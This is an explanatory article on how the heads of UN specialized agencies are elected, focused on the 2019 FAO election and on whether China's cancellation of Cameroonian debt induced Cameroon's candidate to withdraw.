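# Debt relief and inducement allegations in elections of UN specialized agency heads

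## How are the heads of UN specialized agencies chosen?

The specialized agencies of the United Nations, such as the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) in Rome and the World Health Organization (WHO) in Geneva, are international organizations with their own treaties, members and budgets. They work with the UN under formal agreements. Each agency's members, or a smaller governing body, elect its executive head, usually called the Director-General or Secretary-General. Governments compete for these posts and have often accused one another of buying support with aid, debt relief or contracts, or of using threats to get it. In the best-known case, the 2019 FAO election, Cameroon's candidate withdrew two months after China cancelled part of Cameroon's debt, and China's candidate won.

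The legal category of specialized agency comes from Article 57 of the UN Charter, which covers agencies that governments set up by agreement among themselves, with wide responsibilities in fields such as health, education and the economy. Article 63 lets the UN's Economic and Social Council negotiate the terms of each agency's relationship with the UN, subject to the General Assembly's approval. The Council may also consult the agencies and make recommendations to them, but the article gives it no power to give them orders or pick their heads.

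UNICEF (the children's fund) and the UN Development Programme are parts of the UN itself, and the UN Secretary-General appoints their heads. Zahran, Fall and Roman-Morey (2009) explain in *Selection and conditions of service of Executive Heads*, a report for the UN's inspectorate, that the Secretary-General in most cases consults the organization's board first, and that the General Assembly usually confirms the choice. The UN's lawyers and the World Food Programme told that programme's board that consultation means asking for members' views, not obtaining their consent. The refugee agency is an exception, because the General Assembly elects its head on the Secretary-General's nomination. A government that wants its national to head UNICEF must therefore mainly convince the Secretary-General, while one that wants to win the FAO post may need the votes of nearly a hundred governments.

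### The FAO: all members vote

The FAO (2017) sets out its procedure in the Basic Texts, which contain its constitution and general rules. The Director-General serves a four-year term and may serve one more. Before each election the Council, a body of 49 member states, sets a three-month period for members to put forward candidates. This period closes at least 30 days before a Council session at which the candidates speak and take questions. The Council may not debate the candidates' statements and answers or draw any conclusion from them, so it does not eliminate candidates. The Conference, which brings together all the members, opens at least 60 days after that session. The candidates speak again, and the election takes place within three working days.

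Each member state has one vote. A state loses its vote when its unpaid contributions equal or exceed what it owed for the previous two calendar years, unless the Conference accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the state's control. The ballot is secret even when only one candidate stands, as in 2023. FAO's *Secret ballot vote for the election of the Director-General* (2023) describes the procedure for that election. Delegates had to vote in person, and 98 of the 194 members had to be in the hall for a quorum. Delegates had to hand over phones and tablets at the entrance to the voting area. One teller then gave each of them a ballot paper, which they marked in a booth and deposited in front of a second teller.

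To win, a candidate needs more than half of the votes cast. Abstentions and defective ballots do not count as votes cast, so they lower the number needed to win. If 190 delegates take part and ten of them abstain or spoil their ballots, 91 votes are enough.

When nobody reaches a majority, the rules eliminate candidates over a series of ballots. If five candidates stand, all five contest the first two ballots, and whoever comes last in the second drops out. Four contest the third ballot, and again the last drops out. Three contest the fourth and fifth, and the last in the fifth drops out. The final two contest a sixth ballot, with further ballots if needed to break a tie. According to a paper for the FAO's legal committee, the 1967 Conference had no such procedure for eliminating candidates and took some 20 days to elect a Director-General. In 2019, Qu Dongyu of China won on the first ballot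 with 108 of the 191 votes cast, according to Chadwick (2019) in *Chinese candidate takes FAO top job amid US concerns*.

### The WHO: a board cuts the field first

At the WHO, nominations go through a smaller body before the final vote. In the current election to succeed Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General invited proposals on 24 April 2026 and governments had until 24 September to send them, according to the WHO's guide to the election (2026). A government may propose more than one person, and they need not be its own nationals. Knowledge Ecology International's *WHO Director-General elections* (2026) lists seven candidates, proposed by Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Belgium, Spain, Indonesia, China and Botswana.

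Under the timetable the WHO (2026) updated in August, interviews of the candidates for Director-General start on 18 November. The Executive Board, made up of 34 member states, meets in late January 2027 to draw up a shortlist of up to five and nominate up to three of them. A second forum follows on 15 March, and in May the World Health Assembly, where every member state has a seat, chooses among the nominees by secret ballot. The winner takes office on 16 August 2027 for five years. Kwon reported in *Meet the Three Finalists for WHO Director-General* that in January 2017 the Board cut six candidates to five, interviewed them behind closed doors and nominated three.

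The extra stage changes where a government has to campaign. Knowledge Ecology International points out that Bhutan, the Solomon Islands and South Sudan have seats on the present Board, while Germany, France, India, Nigeria and South Africa do not. Its list also shows that three of the seven governments with a candidate (China, Saudi Arabia and Spain) will take part in narrowing the field. Indonesia has a candidate but no seat. Governments also compete for the seats. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Executive Board adopts process for election of next Director General* mentions that Russia ran for one that Georgia won.

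Other agencies use different procedures. Under a 1947 text of the UNESCO Constitution held in the National Library of New Zealand, the Executive Board nominates a Director-General and the General Conference makes the appointment. The International Labour Organization (ILO) leaves the choice to its Governing Body, which includes employers and workers as well as governments. The International Civil Aviation Organization's Secretary General is appointed by its Council, which is also smaller than the full membership. The majority needed to win also varies by agency. The table gives the terms for UNESCO and the ILO as Zahran and colleagues recorded them in 2009.

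| Agency | Role of the smaller body | Role of the full membership | Term | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAO | Council hears the candidates but makes no recommendation | Elects by secret ballot, with more than half of the votes cast | 4 years | 2 terms |
| WHO | Executive Board nominates up to three | Chooses among the nominees by secret ballot | 5 years | 2 terms |
| UNESCO | Executive Board nominates | Appoints on the Board's nomination | 4 years | 2 terms |
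| ILO | Governing Body makes the choice | None | 5 years | 2 terms |

### Small states, blocs and withdrawals

The next FAO election is in mid-2027. EEAS's *EU Heads of Missions meeting*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, gives the number of voting members as 193, so a candidate needs 97 votes to win if every member casts a valid vote. Each member has one vote, regardless of its population, wealth or contribution to the FAO's budget. A candidate who ignores the small states of Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific therefore gives up a large share of the votes needed for a majority. Many of these states are also poor, which raises concern about inducements, because a road or a cancelled loan that is a minor expense for a large creditor can matter a great deal to a government with a small budget. But poor states also care who runs the FAO because its technical assistance matters most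 to them, so an inducement is not the only possible reason for one of them to vote for a generous donor's candidate.

To avoid having to win 97 votes one at a time, candidates seek the endorsement of a regional organization or some other group, whose members then undertake to vote together. These endorsements are political promises with no standing under the FAO's rules. They carry weight partly because of the idea that each region should have its turn. Zahran and colleagues found no provision for regional rotation in the specialized agencies' statutes, apart from a clause on geographical distribution at the International Telecommunication Union, but they heard of an informal understanding among governments that posts should rotate. They found that governments had generally not kept to it.

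The EU has been slow to agree on which candidate to endorse for the 2027 FAO election. Three members have candidates: Ireland has Phil Hogan, a former EU commissioner, Italy has Maurizio Martina, a deputy head of the FAO, and Spain has its agriculture minister, Luis Planas. In April 2026, Changeur's *Luis Planas hopes for swift agreement on European candidacy* reported that Planas wanted a joint European candidate, which he said had not happened for half a century. In May, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the Cypriot agriculture minister telephoned every EU government to ask whom it preferred and whether any of the three might withdraw. The aim was a decision by July. Spain was still backing Planas that month, according to Europa Press' *España insiste en la candidatura de Planas para la FAO* (2026), and Hogan was still running against the other two in late September, according to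 The Irish Times' *Not in Europe's interest 'to have multiple candidates in UN election'* (2026).

Agreeing on one candidate would secure 27 votes, more than a quarter of those needed for a majority. A split does less harm under the FAO's rules than it would if the largest single share won, because supporters of an eliminated candidate can regroup in the next ballot. The harm is more likely to come during the campaign. Three European candidates seeking support from the same African or Latin American governments cannot each offer a clear prospect of winning, and those governments may commit to someone else. At the WHO, a split can do harm sooner because the Board puts forward at most three candidates.

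This is one reason why candidates often withdraw. Chadwick (2019) reported in *Race to lead FAO nears the finishing line* that five people entered the 2019 FAO race and three reached the vote, after Cameroon's and India's candidates had left. For the next election, the FAO (2023) announced three candidates in March, but when the Council prepared to hear them, an FAO paper listed only Qu. A government may withdraw its candidate because it has too few pledged votes or because its regional group has settled on someone else. It may also hope for help with another post in return. While the EU was looking for a single FAO candidate, it was also backing candidates for the World Food Programme and for IFAD, the UN's fund for agricultural development.

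Sometimes a government decides not to run a candidate before it has formally nominated anyone. When Germany was considering a candidate for the WHO, Health Policy Watch's *WHO Opens Nominations for Next Director General* raised the possibility that it would support an ally's candidate instead, and no German nominee is among the seven. The FAO's election rule does not mention withdrawal, so a government that withdraws its candidate need not give a reason. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether it did so because the candidate lacked votes or because it was paid.

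### What counts as an inducement

An inducement is a benefit that a government offers, or a harm that it threatens, to win another state's vote, its endorsement or the withdrawal of its candidate. A quid pro quo is an exchange in which one side gives something on condition that the other does something in return. An offer that the other state turns down is therefore an inducement but not a quid pro quo. The condition is usually the hard part to prove, because a creditor may cancel a debt in the hope of goodwill and the debtor may return the favour without being asked. The election result could be the same as if they had struck a bargain. Benefits can also go to delegates personally, and Zahran and colleagues heard allegations of gifts and tour invitations as well as promised contracts.

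Ordinary lobbying is legitimate and unavoidable. The WHO expressly allows governments and candidates to hold meetings and make visits, and asks them to disclose these activities and their funding. Candidates also make promises. Hogan wants to involve the FAO more closely in talks with Russia and Ukraine, according to The Irish Times' *Phil Hogan would seek Donald Trump's help to restore grain corridor* (2026). This promise is lobbying because the many grain-importing countries that would gain from a restored corridor would do so however they had voted. A benefit becomes an inducement when a government ties it to the vote.

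Aid blurs this line. Health Policy Watch quoted a WHO source who thought Germany could not claim the top post while cutting its health funding to other member states. The source assumed that governments remember who has paid for what, though the account mentioned no bargain being offered or refused. A donor who knows this can build up support for years without ever stating a condition.

Vote trading between elections is a different practice. One government might support another's candidate to head the FAO in return for support for its own bid for a UN Security Council seat. This conditional exchange is a quid pro quo, and on a loose reading each vote is a benefit offered for the other. It deserves separate treatment because every state has one vote to trade, so Bhutan can deal with China on roughly equal terms, whereas very few states can cancel another's debts.

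Threats fall within the definition of an inducement, but they are harder to detect than offers. A government that offers a loan must pay when the offer succeeds, and the payment usually leaves a record that a journalist or a parliament can find. A government that threatens to close a market or end an aid programme pays nothing extra if the other side gives in. The market stays open and the aid continues, so an outsider will find nothing unusual in the trade and aid figures.

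## What happened in the 2019 election at the FAO?

By the deadline of 28 February 2019, five governments had nominated candidates to succeed José Graziano da Silva of Brazil, whose second and last term ended in July. The FAO announced the names on 4 March: Médi Moungui of Cameroon, Qu Dongyu of China, Catherine Geslain-Lanéelle of France, Davit Kirvalidze of Georgia and Ramesh Chand of India. Qu was China's vice-minister of agriculture and a biologist by training. Geslain-Lanéelle had been a senior official in the French agriculture ministry and had run the European Food Safety Authority. Kirvalidze had twice been Georgia's agriculture minister.

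Moungui was the first candidate to withdraw. He announced his decision in a letter dated 21 March, about two months after China agreed to cancel a debt that CNN (2019) put at $78.4 million.

The FAO scheduled the Council hearing for 11 April. FAO's *Address by Candidates for the Post of Director-General* (2019) allotted each candidate 90 minutes, including ten minutes of questions from each of seven regional groups. Canada and the US, the only two members of the North American group, therefore had as much time for questions as the whole African group. The US asked Qu how members could be sure that he would act independently of Beijing. According to Chadwick, he answered that he was a scientist and not a typical Chinese official. He also promised to give up his ministry post if he won.

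India withdrew Chand on 13 June, after months of campaigning and ten days before the vote, and notified the FAO by letter. Chadwick still did not know the reason on election day, but a source at the FAO thought the decision had come from the prime minister rather than the campaign. India may have concluded that Chand could not win, or it may have wanted something in return for his withdrawal, but Chadwick reported no benefit. India's representative congratulated Qu after the vote, according to NDTV's *China's Qu Dongyu elected FAO head after Indian candidate backs out* (2019), but diplomats routinely congratulate winners, so this is not evidence of a deal.

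Chand's withdrawal left Qu as the only candidate from the Group of 77 and China (G77), a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that negotiate together at the UN. According to *G77 & China Plenary members reached a consensus* (Lin, 2019), the group's members in Rome endorsed him on 17 June. Three of the original five candidates came from the group, so it could hardly have united behind one of them in early March. India's withdrawal mattered at least as much for the endorsement as Cameroon's, because Chand had competed for the group's support until four days before it.

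### The rival campaigns

China campaigned through its ministers, often in meetings that also dealt with trade. In late March, Uruguay's foreign minister announced his country's support for Qu while meeting a Chinese vice-premier in Montevideo, according to MercoPress' *Uruguay supports China's candidate as next FAO Director General* (2019). China was Uruguay's main trading partner and a large buyer of its beef and soybeans. Brazil's agriculture minister, Tereza Cristina, went to China in May to seek export licences for more Brazilian meatpackers. On 21 June she met her Chinese counterpart, Han Changfu, in Rome and promised to help win over undecided governments. Agência Brasil's *Brazil backs Chinese candidate in FAO election* (2019) adds that Han asked for help with Latin America and even with the G7, which includes France, and urged her to return to China to do more business. China also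 courted African governments in the months before the vote, which Africanews' *View for Africa there's more than just money to repaying Chinese debt* (2019) described as a concerted diplomatic offensive.

The Brazilian and Uruguayan reports mention votes and trade together, but neither describes one as a condition of the other. Brazil's public news agency, Agência Brasil, also published the details of Han's requests, which would be odd if the two ministers had thought the arrangement improper. Brazil, Uruguay and Argentina all supported Qu, and they had a policy reason to prefer him to a European candidate. They export a lot of food, and according to Agência Brasil, Qu wanted the FAO to promote farm trade free of restrictions that had no scientific basis.

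The EU had agreed on Geslain-Lanéelle as its joint candidate. France and the EU sent a large group of staff to Rome to lobby for her, according to Chadwick's source at the FAO. Luis Planas overlooked her candidacy when he said in 2026 that Europe had not had a joint candidate for half a century.

The US wanted to stop Qu but would not support Geslain-Lanéelle. According to *Outfoxed and Outgunned* (Lynch and Gramer 2019), Kevin Moley, who oversaw the State Department's relations with international organizations, told a gathering of American diplomats in January that defeating China's candidate would be a major foreign-policy goal. The US supported Kirvalidze, although many working-level staff at the State Department and the National Security Council preferred Geslain-Lanéelle. The US government had reservations about France's approach to food security and to genetically modified crops, which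 the EU regulates much more strictly than the US would like.

Geslain-Lanéelle tried to remove this obstacle at a meeting with American officials in Washington on 15 May. GMWatch's *Catherine Geslain-Lanéelle tells US she would be more open to its interests* (2019) reproduces a Guardian report based on the American government's record of the meeting. According to this record, she said that she would not defend the EU's position on GM crops and that the FAO would be more open to American interests under her leadership. She also promised to appoint an American deputy director if she won. When the Guardian asked about the offer, her campaign manager and the French embassy pointed to a public speech in April in which she had supported GM crops and gene editing. Qu had been more cautious about GM crops, so her position was closer to Washington's than his was.

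The speech shows that she had not hidden her support for GM crops, but it does not address the deputy's post. Unlike a general promise about farm policy, that post would have benefited one member in particular. Whether it was an inducement depends on whether she tied it to American support, and the Guardian's account records only the condition that she win. This is one of the few private offers alleged in the race that have a written record, and it came from China's main opponent.

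Kirvalidze had a weak campaign organization. Georgia's ambassador in New York oversaw the campaign, and European diplomats told Lynch and Gramer that other Georgian officials were largely absent from Rome, where the voting would take place. American advisers from outside the US government managed the campaign there. One US official called the strategy "bonkers".

Chadwick's outlet obtained an informal diplomatic paper that the US circulated among FAO members before the vote. In it, the US said its main objective was to beat the Chinese candidate, Qu, and asked members to support whichever of his two rivals was better placed in each round. It claimed that Chinese heads of Interpol, the International Telecommunication Union and the International Civil Aviation Organization had favoured Chinese foreign policy, and that Qu had disregarded sexual harassment and whistleblower protection. The voting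 advice suited the FAO's elimination rules, but it could work only if Qu failed to win the first ballot.

### The vote

The members voted on 23 June. Qu received 108 votes, Geslain-Lanéelle 71 and Kirvalidze 12. The total was 191 (FAO, 2019), so three of the 194 member countries did not cast a valid vote.

Lynch and Gramer found that American diplomats had initially expected Kirvalidze to get at least 60 votes, which was at least 48 more than he received. Some governments may have changed their minds under pressure or in return for a benefit. Others may have promised the Americans votes they didn't intend to give, since the ballot was secret. The G77's endorsement was also an unreliable guide to the vote. The group has more than 130 members, and at least 20 of them must have failed to vote for the candidate it had endorsed.

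The split between the US and the EU embarrassed both, but it did not decide the result by itself. If all of Kirvalidze's supporters had voted for Geslain-Lanéelle, she would have had 83 votes, still 13 short of a majority. A joint campaign from January might also have won over some of Qu's supporters, but the totals do not show how many.

### Could Cameroon's candidate have forced a second ballot?

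Qu needed 96 of the 191 votes cast for a majority and had 12 to spare. Another candidate would have had to take at least 13 votes from him to force a second ballot. Votes taken from Geslain-Lanéelle or Kirvalidze would have made no difference. Abstentions would have hurt Qu less than defections because the FAO does not count them as votes cast. It would have taken 25 abstentions among his supporters to deny him a majority, leaving him with exactly half the votes, 83 of 166.

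Moungui would have been the only African in the race. Africa has 54 countries, so he could have taken 13 votes from Qu by winning about a quarter of them, provided they would all otherwise have voted for Qu. Clarke, in *Why does new Chinese head of UN food agency feed US suspicion?*, attributed Qu's victory largely to support from Africa and Latin America, which suggests that Qu had plenty of African votes to lose. If Moungui had instead drawn votes from all three candidates in proportion to their totals, he would have needed 23 to take 13 from Qu.

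These are not large numbers for a regional candidate, but there are reasons to doubt that Moungui would have reached them. Some of the French-speaking governments that might have supported him may have voted for Geslain-Lanéelle, and those votes would not have come out of Qu's total. Jacques Diouf of Senegal had led the FAO from 1994 to 2011, so Moungui could not easily argue that it was Africa's turn. Without a count of the pledges he had in March, any estimate of his support is guesswork, and even a count could be far off, as the American forecast for Kirvalidze was.

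Even if Moungui had forced a second ballot, Qu would probably have won it. The table shows what would have happened if Moungui had taken exactly 13 votes, all from Qu.

| Candidate | Actual first ballot | With 13 of Qu's votes going to Moungui |
|---|---|---|
| Qu Dongyu | 108 | 95 |
| Catherine Geslain-Lanéelle | 71 | 71 |
| Davit Kirvalidze | 12 | 12 |
| Médi Moungui | not standing | 13 |
| Needed to win | 96 | 96 |

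All four candidates would have stood again in the second ballot. Qu would have needed one more vote to win, and Geslain-Lanéelle would have needed 25 more. She would have had to gain every vote cast for Kirvalidze and Moungui, including those of 13 governments that chose Qu over her in the real election.

A stronger showing by Moungui would have made the contest more open. If he had taken 30 votes from Qu, more than half the number of African countries, Qu would have led Geslain-Lanéelle by only 78 to 71. The US advice to unite behind the best-placed rival would then have had some purpose, and delegates would have seen that Qu could lose. But China would have had the same time between ballots to find the votes it lacked, and it already had more votes than anyone else.

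Moungui's withdrawal may have affected the campaign more than the vote count. If he and Chand had both stayed in the race, the G77 would have had three candidates and probably would not have endorsed any of them. African governments would also have had a polite reason to refuse China an early commitment.

### Other allegations

The debt relief allegation was one of several in the race. Lynch and Gramer, who interviewed nearly two dozen officials and experts, reported an allegation that China had threatened smaller and developing countries with economic retaliation if they opposed it. The US also mentioned "instances of pressure" in its paper to members, but the passage Chadwick quotes identifies no country or incident, and the US was campaigning against Qu. None of the three candidates responded to Chadwick's requests for comment on the day of the vote.

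Five months later, Kip Tom, the American ambassador to the UN agencies in Rome, told a Senate subcommittee about the FAO's new leadership and its management problems, but did not repeat the charge or make any other accusation about the election (Tom, 2019, *Testimony of Ambassador Kip Tom*). This is only weak evidence in China's favour, because Tom had to go on working with Qu.

China may not have needed to make explicit threats. In *FAO victory fails to ease China's anger*, Roberts suggested that delegates feared for their countries' exports after seeing how China had treated Canada since the arrest there of the Chinese executive Meng Wanzhou. Roberts quoted no delegate saying so, and the ban on Canadian meat that prompted the article came two days after the vote. The idea is still plausible because relations between China and Canada had been bad for months, but a vote cast out of general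 caution is not the result of an inducement.

A separate allegation concerned the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Shortly before the vote, an editorial in the journal Nature said that China, according to reports, was openly using these investments to gain votes for Qu. The editorial also described the whole process as full of "political horse-trading", as quoted in InDepthNews' *China Bags Yet Another Trophy with Qu Dongyu as FAO Chief*. The quoted passages name no project and no government that changed its vote. Italy joined the initiative in March 2019 but still voted for Geslain-Lanéelle. It told both France and China in advance, according to ANSA's *Italy voted for French candidate* (2019). However, Italy is a rich EU member, and a poor country awaiting Chinese investment might have behaved differently.

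The Diplomat's *Trouble at the UN* (2022) also cites diplomatic sources who accused China of pressing developing countries for evidence of how they had voted. It identifies neither the sources nor any of the countries. A photograph of the ballot paper would let a government check that it had got the vote it paid for. Western governments had raised concerns about phones before the election. The FAO's published arrangements for 2019 provided for collecting phones from people attending the count but did not mention delegates in the voting booth. Western governments later drew up a voluntary code of conduct, and China and like-minded states opposed stricter rules, arguing that states have a sovereign right to photograph their ballots. That argument does not settle whether China asked for photographs in 2019.

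The allegations extended beyond China to France and the EU. A source directly involved in the race told Lynch and Gramer that Georgia had faced "dirty politics" from French and EU officials who wanted it to drop Kirvalidze and support Geslain-Lanéelle. Asking an ally to stand aside is ordinary lobbying, and the remark does not specify any offer or threat that would go beyond it.

Both main campaigns complained about Graziano da Silva, the outgoing Director-General. Chadwick's source said the French side thought he favoured China and the Chinese side thought he favoured France, although the French complained more loudly. SeafoodSource's *New FAO boss was key China emissary on fisheries deals* mentions a report that he lobbied Latin American governments for Qu. If he did, he was not neutral, but he was also supporting his own government's chosen candidate.

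### Explanations that need no inducement

Qu was a credible candidate. Nature considered all three finalists well qualified, though it criticised China's methods. Qu had 30 years of experience, including work on digital technology in farming and small loans in rural areas, according to Kuwait Times' *Qu Dongyu becomes first Chinese to head UN food agency FAO*. Critics found his English poor, but this would matter less to governments that wanted a Director-General from a developing country. His two remaining rivals were both from Europe, one backed by the EU and the other by the United States. Most FAO members are developing countries, and Qu could point to China's record in reducing hunger and poverty.

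China also wanted the post badly. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a research organization on conflict, said that Beijing had been pushing hard for senior UN jobs. China explained in its bid letter, the Kuwait Times report adds, that swine fever and the trade war with the US had made food a top priority for its government. By then China was the third-largest contributor to the FAO, with $21 million for the year against India's $2 million, according to Lokmat Times (2019). A member that pays more and sends its ministers to campaign will usually win some votes without buying them.

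The American campaign probably helped Qu too. Governments that had no quarrel with Beijing had little reason to choose a Director-General to defeat China, the objective set out in the US paper. Kirvalidze also promised a management review of the FAO and new programmes. Roberts thought delegates saw more to gain from Qu, who seemed likely to leave the agency much as it was. This may explain some of Kirvalidze's poor result, but many reform-minded governments could have voted for Geslain-Lanéelle instead, and she lost by 37 votes.

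These explanations make Qu's victory unsurprising, and the Associated Press (2019) described him as the front-runner as voting began. Inducements are still possible, because a government can pay for votes that it turns out not to need. They would account for Qu's first-ballot majority only if they brought him at least 13 votes that would otherwise have gone to a rival. The G77 united behind Qu only after Cameroon and India had withdrawn, so if China paid for either withdrawal, the payment also helped to produce the group's endorsement.

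## Was Chinese debt relief the price of Cameroon's withdrawal?

The allegation became widely known through an article that Lynch and Gramer published in the American magazine Foreign Policy on 23 October 2019, four months after the vote. They reported allegations that China had forgiven tens of millions of dollars of an African state's debt "in exchange for withdrawing its candidate". In the introduction, they did not attribute the charge to anyone or present it as their own finding. The people they quoted on the campaign include unnamed American officials and European diplomats, whose governments had backed the losing candidates. The charge could have come from someone who knew of a bargain, or from a diplomat who inferred one from the publicly known debt relief and withdrawal.

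On 10 July, Africanews' *For Africa there's more than just money to repaying Chinese debt* (2019) had already reported that Moungui had withdrawn "ostensibly at the behest of China" and that Beijing had recently written off part of Cameroon's debt. It gave no source for the connection. The October article is therefore weak as independent confirmation, since its sources may have been repeating a months-old story.

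Nobody disputes that China cancelled the debt or that Moungui withdrew, but it is less clear whether one led to the other. President Paul Biya led Cameroon's dealings with China, and Yang Jiechi, a senior Chinese diplomat and Politburo member, visited him in January 2019. China Eximbank, a state bank that finances Chinese exports, had made most of the larger loans.

| Date | Moungui's candidacy | Cameroon's debt to China |
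|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2018 | | China pledges to cancel certain interest-free loans due by the end of 2018 |
| 3 December 2018 | Cameroon nominates Moungui | |
| 16 January 2019 | | Cameroon proposes new terms for its Eximbank loans |
| 18 January 2019 | | Yang meets Biya, and China agrees to cancel overdue interest-free loans |
| February 2019 | The African Union endorses Moungui | |
| 21 March 2019 | Moungui withdraws | |
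| Early April 2019 | | Cameroon and Eximbank agree in principle on a rescheduling |
| 23 June 2019 | The FAO elects Qu | |
| July 2019 | | Cameroon and Eximbank conclude the rescheduling |

### Moungui's nomination and withdrawal

Cameroon nominated Moungui before Yang's visit, so the January cancellation could have been a payment for withdrawing him. Lejeune Mbella Mbella, Cameroon's foreign minister, signed the nomination letter on 3 December 2018, two days after nominations opened, and the embassy in Rome forwarded it on 18 December. Both documents appear in FAO's *Appointment of the Director-General* (2019). Yang arrived 46 days after the letter was signed and, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, met both Biya and Mbella Mbella, which gave him an opportunity to raise the nomination with the minister who had made it.

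The FAO did not plan to circulate the nominations until a week after the February deadline. China could still have known about Moungui in January, because a government seeking votes for a candidate has to tell other governments about him.

Three weeks after Yang's visit, the African Union's Executive Council, which consists mainly of foreign ministers, endorsed Moungui. The union's *Decision on African Candidatures within the International System* lists him with two other Cameroonians, one standing for judge at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea and the other for deputy head of the Universal Postal Union.

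This endorsement fits poorly with the theory that Biya agreed on 18 January to withdraw Moungui in exchange for debt relief. He would have had to let other African governments commit themselves to a candidate he had already agreed to withdraw. He might have done so to conceal the deal, or because he had not told the diplomats handling the endorsement. The two governments could also have made the deal later, in the six weeks before Moungui withdrew. But China had promised the cancellation by then, and could have used it as leverage only by threatening not to carry it out.

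The endorsement also made the withdrawal more valuable to China. While Moungui was a candidate, any African government that promised its vote to Qu would have gone against the African Union's choice.

Moungui announced his withdrawal on the letterhead of Cameroon's embassy in Rome. He cited practical circumstances and personal considerations arising from concern for Cameroon's higher bilateral and multilateral interests. This wording comes from FAO's *تعيين المدير العام* (2019), an Arabic edition of the notice to members that translates the French original. He wished all the remaining candidates success and endorsed none. FAO told its members that the letter came from the government of Cameroon, although Moungui had signed it himself.

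The mention of bilateral interests comes closest to an admission in the public documents. It implies that Cameroon's relations with at least one other country influenced the decision. China is the obvious possibility, since it was by far Cameroon's largest creditor, but France, a former colonial power in Cameroon, also had a candidate in the race. The multilateral interests could include electing the two other Cameroonian candidates, who would need votes from many governments in 2020. "Practical circumstances" may mean only that Moungui was short of votes.

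### How much debt did China cancel?

Hua Chunying, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, told CNN that China had agreed to waive the interest-free intergovernmental debt that Cameroon had not repaid by the end of 2018. Her quoted statement contains no amount, but CNN put the debt at $78.4 million. StopBlaBlaCam, a Cameroonian fact-checking site, put it at 45 billion CFA francs (the currency Cameroon shares with its neighbours), the same sum at the exchange rate of the time. The figure that first attracted attention, 3 trillion CFA francs or $5.2 billion, was wrong. CNN traced it to a Chinese news report, and it was close to the total Cameroon had borrowed from China since 2000.

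Cameroon's debt office recorded a much lower figure, according to Business in Cameroon (2021). It reported that in 2019 China cancelled about 21 billion CFA francs (some $37 million) of debts that Cameroon should have settled in 2018. The two figures may cover different periods. Hua's description would include arrears from earlier years, whereas the debt office may have counted only payments due in 2018. However, CGTN Africa's *China writes off nearly $78 million of Cameroon's debt*, a report from the Chinese state broadcaster, described the whole $78 million as due in 2018. The higher figure is the better guide to what China announced in January, while the lower one may be closer to what Cameroon eventually removed from its books.

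Both sums are small beside what Cameroon owed China. CNN, using figures from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), put Cameroon's total debt at 5.8 trillion CFA francs and China's share at about a third, or about 1.93 trillion. CGTN Africa gave a higher figure of almost $5.7 billion. *Debt Relief with Chinese Characteristics* (Acker, Brautigam and Huang, 2020) reports that Cameroon signed $5.6 billion in loans with Chinese lenders between 2000 and 2018. CGTN's figure is nearly the same, so it is probably also a total of loans signed, which would include money that Cameroon had already repaid or had not yet received, rather than the outstanding debt.

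| Amount cancelled | Share of 1.93 trillion CFA francs | Share of $5.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 45 billion CFA francs ($78.4 million) | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| 21 billion CFA francs (about $37 million) | 1.1% | 0.6% |

The small share does not rule out that China bought the withdrawal. Moungui was unlikely to win, so Cameroon would have given up little by withdrawing him, and even $37 million would have been a lot to receive in return. However, the relief was worth less to Cameroon than its face value. The loans were already overdue, and Acker and colleagues found that China had not pressed hard for repayment of earlier interest-free loans. If Cameroon did not expect to have to repay, the cancellation saved it little cash.

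### Was the cancellation routine?

China's president, Xi Jinping, promised this kind of relief to African leaders at a summit in Beijing on 3 September 2018, in a speech titled *Work Together for Common Development and a Shared Future* (Xi 2018). The promise covered interest-free government loans due by the end of that year. It applied to African countries that had diplomatic relations with China and were least developed, heavily indebted and poor, landlocked, or small islands.

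Cameroon qualified as a heavily indebted poor country. *De la rhétorique du gagnant-gagnant à la réalité*, a study by the Cameroonian political scientist Pokam (2022), reports that Cameroon recognised the government in Beijing in 1971 and benefited from the international debt relief programme for such countries in 2006. The cancellation Hua described covered the same type of loan and had the same cut-off date as Xi's pledge, which he made three months before Cameroon nominated Moungui.

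StopBlaBlaCam dated the promise even earlier, to Biya's state visit to China on 22–24 March 2018, but cited no document. If it was right, China had promised the relief more than eight months before Cameroon had a candidate to withdraw.

China had also cancelled Cameroonian debt several times before. Acker and colleagues counted nine pledges of this kind between 2000 and 2018 and 94 cancellations in Africa between 2000 and 2019. Cameroon received five of the cancellations, and only Zambia received more. CNN listed three of Cameroon's earlier cancellations, each made after a general pledge.

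| Cancellation | Amount | Preceding pledge |
|---|---|---|
| November 2001 | $34 million | October 2000 |
| 2007 | $32 million | November 2006 |
| August 2010 | $30 million, or about $4 million | November 2009 |
| January 2019 | $78.4 million, or about $37 million | September 2018 |

AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese development finance, found that the 2007 agreement covered Cameroon's debts up to the end of 2005, the same cut-off as in the November 2006 pledge. The two amounts for 2010 differ in currency. CNN reported $30 million, but AidData's *Chinese Government cancels RMB 30 million of Government of Cameroon's outstanding debt* records 30 million yuan, which was worth less than a sixth as much.

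The FAO did not elect a head in 2001, 2007 or 2010, so an FAO race cannot explain those cancellations. China also cancelled more than 10 billion CFA francs of Cameroon's interest-free loans in 2020, when Cameroon had no candidate to withdraw. A cancellation in early 2019 was therefore likely even without a bargain, so it adds little support to the allegation.

The amount looks less routine. At $78.4 million, the relief was more than twice as large as any earlier cancellation in the table. Part of the reason may be that unpaid loans had built up over nine years in which no new pledge covered Cameroon. The November 2009 pledge covered heavily indebted poor countries in Africa, but the 2010 and 2015 pledges were for least developed, landlocked and small island countries, and Cameroon belongs to none of these groups. Xi's 2018 pledge was the next to include it.

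Adjusting for inflation also narrows the gap. AidData's *Chinese Government cancels $34 million of the Government of Cameroon's outstanding obligations* values the 2001 relief at $85 million in 2021 dollars. If the debt office's lower figure for 2019 is correct, the gap is small even before the adjustment.

China gave other countries similar relief. Africanews' *China forgives Ethiopia's interest free loans, PM in Beijing for forum* (2019) reported that China forgave Ethiopia's interest-free loans in April 2019. Ethiopia had no candidate in the FAO race, but it did have a vote, so its case does not show that China kept debt relief separate from the election. Acker and colleagues quoted an August 2019 newspaper article that listed Kenya, Botswana, Ethiopia and Cameroon as countries whose debts China had written off.

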